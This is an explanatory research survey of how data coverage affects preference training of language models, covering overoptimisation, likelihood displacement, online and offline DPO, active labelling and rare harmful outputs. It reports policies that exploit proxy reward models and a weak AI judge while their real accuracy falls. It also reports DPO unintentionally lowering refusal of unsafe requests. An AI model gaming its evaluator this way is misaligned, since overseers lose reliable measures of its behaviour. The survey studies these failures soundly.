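Several preference datasets include multi-turn conversations, but the conversations are short. An HH-RLHF conversation typically includes about four comparisons, a Community Alignment conversation runs for two to four turns, and HelpSteer3 averages 3.5 turns of context. In HelpSteer3, annotators judge only the last reply, and other models wrote the earlier ones. A deployed model, by contrast, has to continue from its own earlier replies, including its mistakes.

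HH-RLHF conversations continue from whichever response the crowdworker chose. Helpful conversations therefore tend to improve as they go on, and adversarial ones get worse. Anthropic's researchers chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they think it is probably poor for teaching good behaviour. The dataset likely lacks examples of how to recover after an unhelpful reply, though they don't measure this.

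Examples of models using tools, such as running code or searching the web, appear to be even rarer. HH-RLHF was designed for purely text-based tasks, and the audit's twelve task categories don't include tool use. This is an inference from the datasets' design, not a count of examples.

### What more labels can fix

More judgements of the same pairs reduce noise. If 60% of people prefer one response, a single annotator picks the other one 40% of the time, while a majority of 11 picks it about 25% of the time. Extra labels also help when a response, like response C in the first section, is in the dataset but few people have judged it. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to tell a divided population from a few careless annotators.

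More labels of the same kind won't correct a bias that annotators share. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, and GPT-4 tends to favour its own style. Nor will they reveal anything about a response nobody has seen, except through the features it shares with others. Most causes of poor coverage therefore need something else:

| Cause | What would fix it | State of the evidence |
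|---|---|---|
| Responses from older or different models | Responses from the model being trained | Sources documented; size of the mismatch inferred |
| Two to four responses per prompt | More responses per prompt | Numbers documented; missing kinds of response mostly inferred |
| Candidates too alike | Deliberately different responses | Measured, for two value dimensions |
| Close calls discarded | Putting the discarded pairs back | Filters documented; harm to coverage inferred |
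| Few tasks and languages | New prompts, with new responses to them | Measured in several open datasets |
| Short conversations and little tool use | Longer interactions, judged throughout | Short conversations documented; lack of tool use inferred |

All of this evidence comes from open datasets, and the largest developers don't publish the preference data they use now. Anthropic published HH-RLHF, but collected it in 2022 with models that are long out of date. Nobody outside these companies can check whether their internal datasets have the same gaps. Coverage may be much better in those datasets, particularly if the companies keep collecting judgements of their latest models' responses.

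## What training experiments show about poor coverage

Models trained on a fixed set of comparisons often get worse once they move far from where they started, as the theory predicts. It is hard to show that poor coverage causes this decline, because experiments that change coverage usually change something else too.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Researchers need to know the true reward to observe overoptimisation, and human comparisons don't reveal it. So in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. Tang and colleagues adapted this design in 2024 to compare online and offline training.

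The researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons, relabelled the comparisons with it, and treated its labels as the ground truth. They then trained offline policies with 770 million parameters directly on the relabelled data using IPO, the squared-loss relative of DPO. For online policies of the same size, they fitted a smaller proxy preference model to the same data, used it to label fresh pairs of responses from the current policy, and trained the policy on those pairs with the IPO loss.

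The experiment covered four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On all four, the win rates of both offline and online policies rose and then fell as their KL divergence from the SFT model grew. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset, even though only the offline runs included a search over training settings.

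The proxy model also agreed with the golden model less often as the online policy moved away from the original responses. This is the most direct evidence in the experiment that poor coverage contributes to overoptimisation. It isn't conclusive, because a better policy may generate pairs of responses that are closer in quality, which are harder to tell apart even with good coverage.

Two other comparisons from 2024 also suggested that coverage matters. According to Pan and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues found that a mismatch between the training data and the base model hurts DPO more than PPO. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues linked the advantage of online training to where the learned reward peaks. According to Tang and colleagues, it found no clear advantage when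 the peak lies among the responses in the dataset. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) add in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that it found online training better at reaching a peak outside the data. Reaching such a peak helps only if the reward model is right about the responses there.

### Training offline on the online data

If online training does better because its data have better coverage, offline training on the same data should do equally well. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every batch from an online run, including the proxy model's labels, then shuffling the batches and training a new policy on them offline from the same starting point. Training on the batches in their original order would reproduce the online run, so the two runs differ only in the order of the data.

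On three of the four datasets, offline training on the shuffled data worked barely better than training on the original offline data. On the fourth, the Chatbot Arena comparisons, it came close to the online result. A little shuffling didn't reduce performance, but shuffling beyond a certain point clearly did. Tang and colleagues conclude that data coverage alone can't explain the gap between online and offline training.

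This result is strong evidence against the idea that offline training only lacks the right responses, but weaker evidence against the theory of coverage. The saved data are an equal mixture of responses from the online run's 4,000 steps, so they cover each step's policy with a ratio of at most 4,000. But the offline run passes through different policies, which these data may cover badly. Song and colleagues' analysis implies that IPO needs all-policy coverage, so covering one good policy well shouldn't be enough.

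In an online run, a response that has become too likely is soon sampled and evaluated by the proxy model. Shuffling the data removes this prompt feedback, because the relevant comparison may appear much earlier or later. Online data needn't be broader than offline data for the feedback to work. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as reshaping a model's behaviour more than broadening it, because the model learns only from what it produces.

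Whether the shuffled data is enough also depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with supervised training on the winner of each pair, offline training on the shuffled data roughly matched online training, which it had not done with IPO. On two of the three datasets tested, larger policies also narrowed the gap between IPO on the shuffled data and online IPO. The gap between online training and training on the original data shrank more slowly.

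Better responses did not fix offline training either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, IPO improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairing responses from step 800 of the online run with responses from step 4,000 didn't help much. Pairing the step 800 responses with responses from the SFT model worked better. Tang and colleagues conclude that at least one response in each pair should come from the model that training starts from.

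Pair coverage may explain why, although the experiment didn't test this. Comparing two strong responses doesn't show how much better either is than what the SFT model writes, just as comparing A with B and C with D didn't show how A compares with C. Tang and colleagues point to a related problem. In theory, IPO should improve on the policy that generated the data, but that result assumes the policy gives every response some probability. In practice, a strong policy concentrates its probability on a small part of the possible responses.

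### When preferred responses become less likely

In all these runs, the preferred responses in the original dataset became less likely during training, and their likelihood fell most steeply in offline training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They used DPO to train OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

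DPO trains a model only to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so both probabilities can fall. Which other tokens become more likely depends on how the model represents them. A language model scores each possible next token by the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the token. Suppose the preferred answer is "No" and the rejected answer is "Never". If the token vectors stay fixed, training on this pair moves the context vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point the same way.

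Here is an invented example in which the first coordinate is how negative a word is:

| Token | Vector | Change in score per unit of training | Probability before | Probability after one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never | (2, 0) | −2 | 5% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46% |

Training had the intended effect on the compared answers, making "No" about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. The features of these two answers differ only in the direction (−1, 1), while those of "Yes" and "No" differ by (−2, 0), a direction the comparison doesn't cover. "Yes", the response that gains the most probability, therefore lacks feature coverage, and the linear coefficient for a policy that writes it is infinite.

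For longer responses, Razin and colleagues computed a similarity score from the model's internal vectors for the two responses in each pair. They then trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by this score. Training on more similar pairs reduced the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the least similar pairs increased it. The number of edits separating the two texts didn't predict whether the preferred responses would become less likely.

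Displacement can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests by training each on pairs of its own responses, with refusals labelled as better. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

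At the start of this experiment, coverage measured by probability ratios was excellent because the responses came from the model being trained. But for over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so comparing them provided no information about whether refusing is better than complying. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss did. Human-labelled responses from various other models also caused no displacement, even though they would normally count as less on-policy.

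A fall in the probability of preferred responses doesn't by itself show poor coverage, because policies trained online also move away from the preferred responses in an old dataset, often towards better ones. The fall is a warning sign when the responses that become more likely differ from the compared ones in ways the preference pairs didn't test. Developers have to sample from the trained model to see which responses those are.

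### Better responses or better contrasts

Some experiments seem to show that other properties of the data matter more than coverage. Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with no prior preference training, on pairs of responses to UltraFeedback prompts. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then varied one response in the pair while holding the other fixed. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the model scored 12.7% before this training.

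| Quality of the varied response | As the winner, against the worst response | As the loser, against the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | |

Improving the winning responses raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the losing responses moved it by at most 2.9. Other benchmarks moved less. In a separate test, widening the quality gap by pairing the same winning responses with worse losing ones gained only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

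This result is consistent with coverage mattering, because a dataset needs better responses to cover a better policy. But Pan and colleagues didn't measure how likely the responses were under the model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the responses' quality from the effect of their coverage.

Adding responses from the model itself (on-policy data) also helped more when the preferred responses were good. With 10% on-policy data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with strong preferred responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with weak ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

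Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the winning responses sets a ceiling on performance. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) exceeded that supposed ceiling with the same starting model. For each prompt, they generated one response with a small model and another with an even smaller one from the same family, then labelled the larger model's response as the winner without anyone judging the pair. They report scores averaged over 11 benchmarks.

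| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Score of the model that wrote the winners | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | Various, mostly stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original one, for which much stronger models wrote the responses and GPT-4o judged them. On AlpacaEval 2, the trained model scored 36.1, about twice the 17.8 of the model that wrote its winning responses. Imitating weak responses doesn't produce this gain. In another test on weak data, supervised training on the winning responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

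The two sets of results may be compatible. Geng and colleagues also find that better winners help, but the benefit mostly levels off once the winners are about as good as the model being trained. Pan and colleagues' weaker winners may have been below that level, though nobody has scored the responses from both studies on the same scale.

### Can feature coverage explain learning from weak data?

Under a probability-ratio coefficient, pairs of weak responses shouldn't support a policy much better than either model that wrote them. Feature coverage allows that improvement, because two weak responses can still show which direction is better. The clearest example is an artificial task in which Geng and colleagues rewarded Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for using bold section headings. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response.

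| Training | Headings after training |
|---|---|
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three headings against three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| Supervised training on three headings | 4.4 |

Reversing the preference reversed the effect, so the contrast caused the change. The result also shows the danger of extrapolating from that contrast, because the comparisons can't show at what point more headings stop being better. The pairs differ by one heading, but the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading and averaged almost 80 more headings than the responses in the data. If headings were the only feature, the linear coefficient would be about 80.

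A theorem in the same paper shows how a strong student can learn from two weaker teachers. The task is to classify points with a linear rule, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels to the other's. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse, but the difference between the teachers points towards the right answer, and with many dimensions their remaining errors rarely align with the student's own. Training also has to stop before the student learns those errors.

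The points in this theorem come from a standard normal distribution, so they vary equally in every direction, which is about the best feature coverage possible. The proof therefore supports learning from weak data when feature coverage is good, but it doesn't show that real preference pairs provide that coverage.

Training on pairs of responses that differ in quality doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues trained a student model with DPO on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The student's gains generally grew with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But when responses from the 72-billion-parameter model were preferred over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models, the student became worse than it was before training. Both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely during training. The researchers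 suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own.

Feature coverage is compatible with all of these results, partly because nobody measured it. Without a measurement, one can explain either success or failure afterwards by supposing that the right features did or didn't vary. Testing this explanation would require measuring the feature coverage coefficient before training and using it to predict the outcome.

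### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues argue that poor coverage is not the main reason online training outperforms offline training. Sampling from the policy adds no information about preferences, and they prove that online and offline training have the same solutions, regardless of coverage, if the models match and optimisation is exact.

Online DPO outperformed offline DPO in experiments on Reddit summaries, although both versions used the same Pythia starting model, settings and number of training steps. The online version drew 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was a fairly steady 10 to 12 points higher across dataset sizes.

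Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple reward model from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best under some simple reward model, while offline training has to search among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. Separate reward models also predicted held-out comparisons better than DPO's implicit reward did.

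The theory predicts that the online advantage disappears when judging is no easier than writing. In a test of this with two-word summaries, further online training gained only about 1 point. It gained nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a particular human-written summary.

The coverage explanation also predicts the two-word result. At the per-token KL divergence of Song and colleagues' smaller summariser, the minimum coefficient is only about 13 for a three-token summary, compared with $3\times10^{19}$ for the full summaries. The ROUGE-L test separates the two explanations better because it doesn't shorten the summaries. But a reward model that isn't given the human-written summary is unlikely to learn this score, so online training might fail for that reason alone.

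Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap between online and offline methods, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. Adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, doesn't fully close the gap, and some methods with no reference policy perform well. Their own online and offline experiments also used the same kind of regularisation.

One of their other experiments is better evidence for coverage than they suggest. The human-labeled dataset compared summaries from a variety of models, while online training used summaries from its own starting model. When the researchers built a new offline dataset from that model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, offline training performed about as well as online training from the same starting model. GPT-4o also judged the final results, so the switch from human labels to its labels may have contributed to the improvement,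 along with the change in summaries. Another round of online training still improved the offline DPO model.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether additional samples simply make optimisation easier. They nearly tripled the number of training examples using new prompts, but the win rate barely changed, which is evidence against that explanation.

The gap may also depend on what the models can represent. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can outperform both standard DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward under some kinds of mismatch between the models and the true answer. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* reports a similar pattern in models that learn from an expert's examples. Offline training matched the expert when the student could represent the expert's policy, but faced a fundamental limit when it couldn't. Neither explanation rules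 out poor coverage as a cause, and more than one cause may operate in the same training run.

### What the experiments isolate

Tang and colleagues' shuffling test isolates the effect of data order, because the responses, preference labels and loss stay the same. Geng and colleagues isolate the effect of the preference's direction by reversing it, and Pan and colleagues isolate the rejected response's contribution by replacing it while keeping the preferred one. Razin and colleagues' filter isolates its effect less cleanly, because removing the pairs with the most similar responses also shrinks the dataset by 95%. The filter worked about as well when they kept up to 15% of the pairs, but they didn't report a comparison that removed the same number at random.

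None of these experiments isolates the effect of the concentrability coefficient. To do that, researchers would have to vary how far the data distribution lies from the policies that training reaches, while holding fixed the prompts, number of pairs, labeller, loss and response quality. They would compute probabilities with open models and use a golden preference model as the ground truth. Response quality would be the hardest to hold fixed, because responses that are unlikely under a model are often much better or much worse than its usual ones. The experiment would also need larger models, because the policies in these studies had at most 11 billion parameters and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that the importance of coverage changes with model size.

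## Collecting new comparisons during training

If annotators keep judging the model's responses while it trains, the data distribution moves with the policy, so the original dataset doesn't have to cover the final policy. Each batch only has to support one policy update, and coverage builds up over the rounds.

### How coverage improves from round to round

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple version of the fresh-label loop described earlier. In this version, DPO fits each new policy to only the latest batch of comparisons, and the KL penalty is always relative to the original reference policy.

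Every policy in their analysis has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}$$

where the features $\phi$ are fixed and training changes only the weights $\theta$. The target is the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, with weights $\theta^*$. The coverage coefficient compares how much the features vary under two policies. It is the smallest $C$ for which the variance under the target, in every direction, is at most $C$ times the variance under the current policy. This is a form of feature coverage, and it never exceeds the largest probability ratio.

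Let $C(r)$ be the worst coefficient among policies whose weights lie within a distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$. If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the target, then after a batch of $n$ comparisons the next policy is, with high probability, within $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \;=\; \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $A$ collects the factors for dimension, reward range and so on. Kim and colleagues call the resulting feedback the coverage improvement principle. A policy closer to the target writes more informative responses, which bring the next policy closer still.

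This rough illustration uses $A=1$ and $C(r)=e^{2r}$, starting at a distance of 3 with batches of 1,000. The last column shows the result of the same formula for a dataset that comes entirely from the reference policy.

| Round | Comparisons so far | Coefficient at the start of the round | Distance after the round | Distance with fixed data of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 403 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
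| 2 | 2,000 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The fixed dataset would need about 360,000 comparisons to match the third round. Most of the improvement in coverage comes from the first batch.

The batches have to be large enough, though. With 40 comparisons per batch, the formula gives a distance of 3.2 after the first round, which is no smaller than at the start, and further rounds don't help. The theorem therefore requires a batch size above a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, where $R$ is the largest distance allowed. Above the threshold, the distance shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor of order $R/\sqrt{n}$.

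The loop needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to get within $\varepsilon$ of the target. In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the initial policy needs at least $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$. Both results assume a KL weight of about $1/R$, which keeps the rewards bounded. If a different model generated the fixed dataset, that model's coverage replaces the initial policy's. Kim and colleagues also suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is bad, and again at the end, when precision matters.

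In this theory, the final policy depends only on the last batch, so a developer who saved that batch could train on it offline, starting from the reference policy, and get the same result. But when Tang and colleagues tried something close to this with IPO in earlier experiments, using pairs from a strong online policy, they barely improved on the SFT model. This may be because $A$ grows when the features hardly vary under the target policy. A policy that writes nearly the same response every time produces pairs with little information, even if its coverage of the target is perfect. Real networks also change their features during training. The principle therefore gives a good reason to expect fresh responses to be more informative, but it doesn't explain why shuffling them should hurt.

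### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues first trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They then ran on-policy DPO for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote two summaries per post and a larger reward model labelled them. A comparison run instead made five passes over the first round's data. The on-policy run kept improving, while the comparison run levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

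The general chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback, and another reward model as the labeller. The starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Off-policy | On-policy, round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 45.4% | |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 44.0% | |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
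| REBEL, corrected | | 39.0% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

The last three methods train the policy on the reward model's score differences instead of on sampled choices. This removes the randomness of individual labels, so the error can shrink roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, though the reward model's mistakes limit how small it can get.

REBEL's decline after the third round illustrates a problem with iterative training. REBEL measures each update against the previous policy instead of the original one, so it applies the reward again every round. In the exact solution, $K$ rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, and the policy eventually puts nearly all its probability on a single response. The corrected version subtracts the reward already applied in earlier rounds.

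These results support collecting new comparisons during training more than they support the coverage theory, because Kim and colleagues report win rates and benchmark scores rather than coverage coefficients. In the chat experiment, a frozen reward model supplied every label, so the results show the value of new responses but not of new human judgements. Offline DPO also did as well or better on some other tests, including TruthfulQA (57.2 against 55.5), which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

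### When the policy never writes the good response

Even with on-policy sampling, a model needs roughly $C(R)$ comparisons before it learns much. If the reference policy almost never writes a good response, there may be nothing useful to label. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls ordinary on-policy sampling passive exploration, because it doesn't encourage the model to try anything new.

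Suppose a prompt has two responses, with true rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy generates the better one once in 22,000 samples. With $\beta=0.05$, the best KL-regularised policy would generate it more than 99.99% of the time, because the reward outweighs the penalty. But after 1,000 on-policy pairs, there is only about a 9% chance that the better response has appeared at all. Until it does, every pair contains two copies of the worse response and provides no signal for updating the policy.

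Xie and colleagues prove that this can last a long time. For small $\beta$, there is a two-response problem on which online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best objective value for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons. That is about six comparisons at $\beta=0.05$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. PPO has the same difficulty because it also samples from its current policy.

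The failure is avoidable because some other data distribution would cover both responses easily. Coverability, which an earlier section introduced briefly, measures the best coverage any distribution could provide for a policy class $\Pi$:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

In the two-response example, showing each response half the time gives a coefficient of at most 2, while the reference policy's all-policy coefficient can be as high as 22,000. For a single prompt, coverability is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives that response, so it depends on how much the policies differ. If 1,000 policies each move 1% of the reference policy's probability onto a response unique to that policy, their coverability is at most 11. If each policy always wrote its unique response instead,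 coverability would be 1,000.

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, seeks out what the reference policy misses. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y$. An annotator compares them, and training minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\big(h_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})-h_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The second term is the usual DPO loss. The first term lowers the probability of responses the reference policy generates, which shifts probability to other responses as far as the comparisons allow. In the example, no comparison counteracts this shift, so the policy trained with XPO starts generating the rare response, and an annotator soon judges it.

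This bonus is the supervised term from the section on pessimism with its sign reversed. Pessimism helps when the data is fixed because no new label can correct an overrated response. In online training, trying a response with a high estimated reward either earns a high reward or produces a label that shows the estimate was wrong. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents both versions of one DPO-based method, pessimistic for fixed data and optimistic for online data. The method also gives each comparison an adjustable noise term, so that a careless or malicious label has less influence.

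With a suitable $\alpha$, the shortfall of XPO's best policy after $T$ comparisons is at most of order

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}}$$

up to a further logarithmic factor, where $R$ is the reward range and $V$ limits the implicit rewards. The reference policy's coverage doesn't appear. However, for an unrestricted class coverability is as large as the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is only useful if the class has more structure than that. The training problem is also non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks, which is when exploration matters most. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO with passive or heuristic exploration using significantly less preference data.

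As in the offline guarantees, the exponential factor $e^{2R}$ comes from near-certain preferences. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* presents an online method whose data requirement grows only polynomially with the reward range, which answers a question Xie and colleagues left open.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can also generate more responses than they can afford to label, then choose which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the usual practice as generating a few responses per prompt and labelling either one pair or all of them. It proposes generating a larger pool and spending the labelling budget on the most informative comparisons.

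Feature coverage suggests picking the pair whose feature difference lies in the direction where the current estimate is most uncertain, which is one of the methods tested in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). In the earlier example with length and accuracy, this method would soon choose pairs that differ in accuracy, because the existing data contain so little information about it. The analysis keeps the language model frozen and trains only a linear reward on top, since the bounds might fail if the features changed.

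The evidence from full training runs is less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with an active method in online DPO, at the same labelling budget. The active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The experiments covered four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and used judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

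Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate. It also took about 20 times as long per training cycle, but this matters less, because even instant selection wouldn't have saved any labels. Oh et al. suggest that random pairs from the current policy are already informative enough.

The one exception was Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where some runs with random selection collapsed and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10% with one judge and 12% with another. Accuracy hardly changed with active selection. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

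This is good evidence against one popular method but not against choosing pairs for coverage. When a pair has a large gap in implicit reward, the policy already predicts the winner with confidence, so the label is informative mainly when that prediction is wrong. The two responses needn't differ in a feature the data have missed. Both methods also chose from responses the current policy had written, so neither could find a kind of response that the policy hadn't produced.

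### Borrowing from imperfect reward models

Another way to save labels is to take responses from other models. In their work on imperfect reward models, Huang and colleagues ask which models to borrow from, and show that with a KL penalty a policy's value limits how badly it can cover the best policy. If $\pi^*$ is the best KL-regularised policy, and log-ratios to the reference policy stay within $R/\beta$, then

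$$C_{\text{avg}}(\pi^*\;\text{relative to}\;\pi)\;\le\;1+\kappa\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ is of order $e^{2R/\beta}$. Without the penalty no such limit exists, because two policies can earn almost the same reward with completely different responses. With it, a developer can look for good coverage by looking for good performance.

The size of $\kappa$ makes this a rough guide at best. For $R=1$ and $\beta=1$, a policy 0.1 below the best has a coefficient of at most 1.9, but at $\beta=0.05$ the bound for the same policy is about $5\times10^{17}$.

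The practical algorithm treats each existing reward model or language model as a possible source of responses. It estimates how often each source beats the current policy, raises the estimates for sources it has tested less, and collects new comparisons on responses from the source with the highest adjusted estimate. The current policy is also a candidate, so the algorithm stops using the other sources once the current policy outperforms them.

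Huang and colleagues tested this on news summaries with an 80-million-parameter T5 model, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. After three rounds, the trained model won 54.0% (±1.2) of comparisons against one trained by ordinary iterative DPO. It won 50.6% (±0.3) against a model that had borrowed from the best source throughout, so the two were about level, although the best source wasn't specified to the algorithm in advance. By the third round, the algorithm had switched back to the trained model's own responses. The gains are real but small, and the model is tiny by current standards.

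### Combining fixed and fresh comparisons

Several of these results favour a mixture of old and new responses. XPO always takes one response in each pair from the reference policy or another fixed source. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage. Based on offline experiments, Tang and colleagues likewise advise including a response from the starting model in each pair. Pan and colleagues' experiments and Meta's Llama 2 project also combined old and new data.

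Kim and colleagues go further and design the fixed half of each batch in advance. They draw it from a distribution over prompts and responses that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. This is called a G-optimal design, a standard idea in experimental design. The other half comes from the current policy. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons is of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ for $d$ features, whatever the reference policy's coverage.

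This shows that well-chosen fixed data can replace exploration in principle, but the method is impractical for text. Computing the design requires optimising over all possible responses to every prompt. The theorem also applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/d$. With $d = 4{,}096$ features and $R = 3$, reaching that accuracy would take roughly 600 billion comparisons, ignoring constants.

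The data that an online loop collects can also improve a later offline run, because it provides the coverage that a pessimistic offline method needs. Huang and colleagues prove that such a method, trained on all the data a good online algorithm collects, eventually approaches the best policy at a rate that doesn't depend on coverability.

### What fresh labels cannot fix

Human labeling is slow, so in the roughly weekly loops that Anthropic and Meta ran, each round of training relied on a reward model that nobody could correct until the next batch of labels arrived. Offline training's coverage problem therefore returned within each round, although the policy moved less far from the labeled data before new labels arrived. Larger policy updates between batches make the problem worse.

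AI judges remove the delay but have coverage problems of their own. Kim and colleagues assume a judge whose choices follow the true preferences, and note that training otherwise converges to the judge's preferences. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the weakest judge often won over 90% of comparisons according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Every round used fresh responses, but the judge was unreliable on the ones the policy had learned to write, so more rounds with the same judge would reinforce the error.

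The starting model also limits which responses passive sampling can find, as the two-response example showed. Exploration weakens that limit, but only for responses the policy class can represent and the judge can recognise as good. New responses don't widen the range of prompts, because the loops in this section all draw prompts from a fixed set or distribution. If role play is rare in the original data, it stays rare however many rounds of labels follow.

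## What poor coverage means for alignment

Even the best offline guarantees address only part of what a developer wants to know about how a model will behave once people use it. If the comparisons come from the reference policy and the method is pessimistic, the trained policy will probably earn nearly as much reward as the best policy the data cover well, and not much less than the reference policy. This guarantee concerns average reward, on prompts like those in the dataset and by the annotators' own standards, so a model can meet it and still occasionally do something terrible.

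### Rare harmful behaviour

Suppose the policy that generated the data produces some harmful behaviour once in a million responses. A dataset of 60,000 comparisons contains 120,000 responses. The chance that none of them shows the behaviour is $(1-10^{-6})^{120{,}000}$, or about 89%, and if none does, the labels provide no direct evidence about it. It would take about 1.5 million comparisons to have a 95% chance of including at least one example, and the label on that one example could easily be wrong.

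A deployed model produces far more responses than any such dataset contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. At a billion responses a day, the model in this example would misbehave about 1,000 times daily.

Failures like this barely affect average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and each failure reduces the reward from 1 to 0, a failure rate of one in 1,000 lowers the average by only 0.001. The best-of-64 guarantee calculated earlier has an error of about 0.02, ignoring constant factors, so it can't rule out a failure rate 20 times as high.

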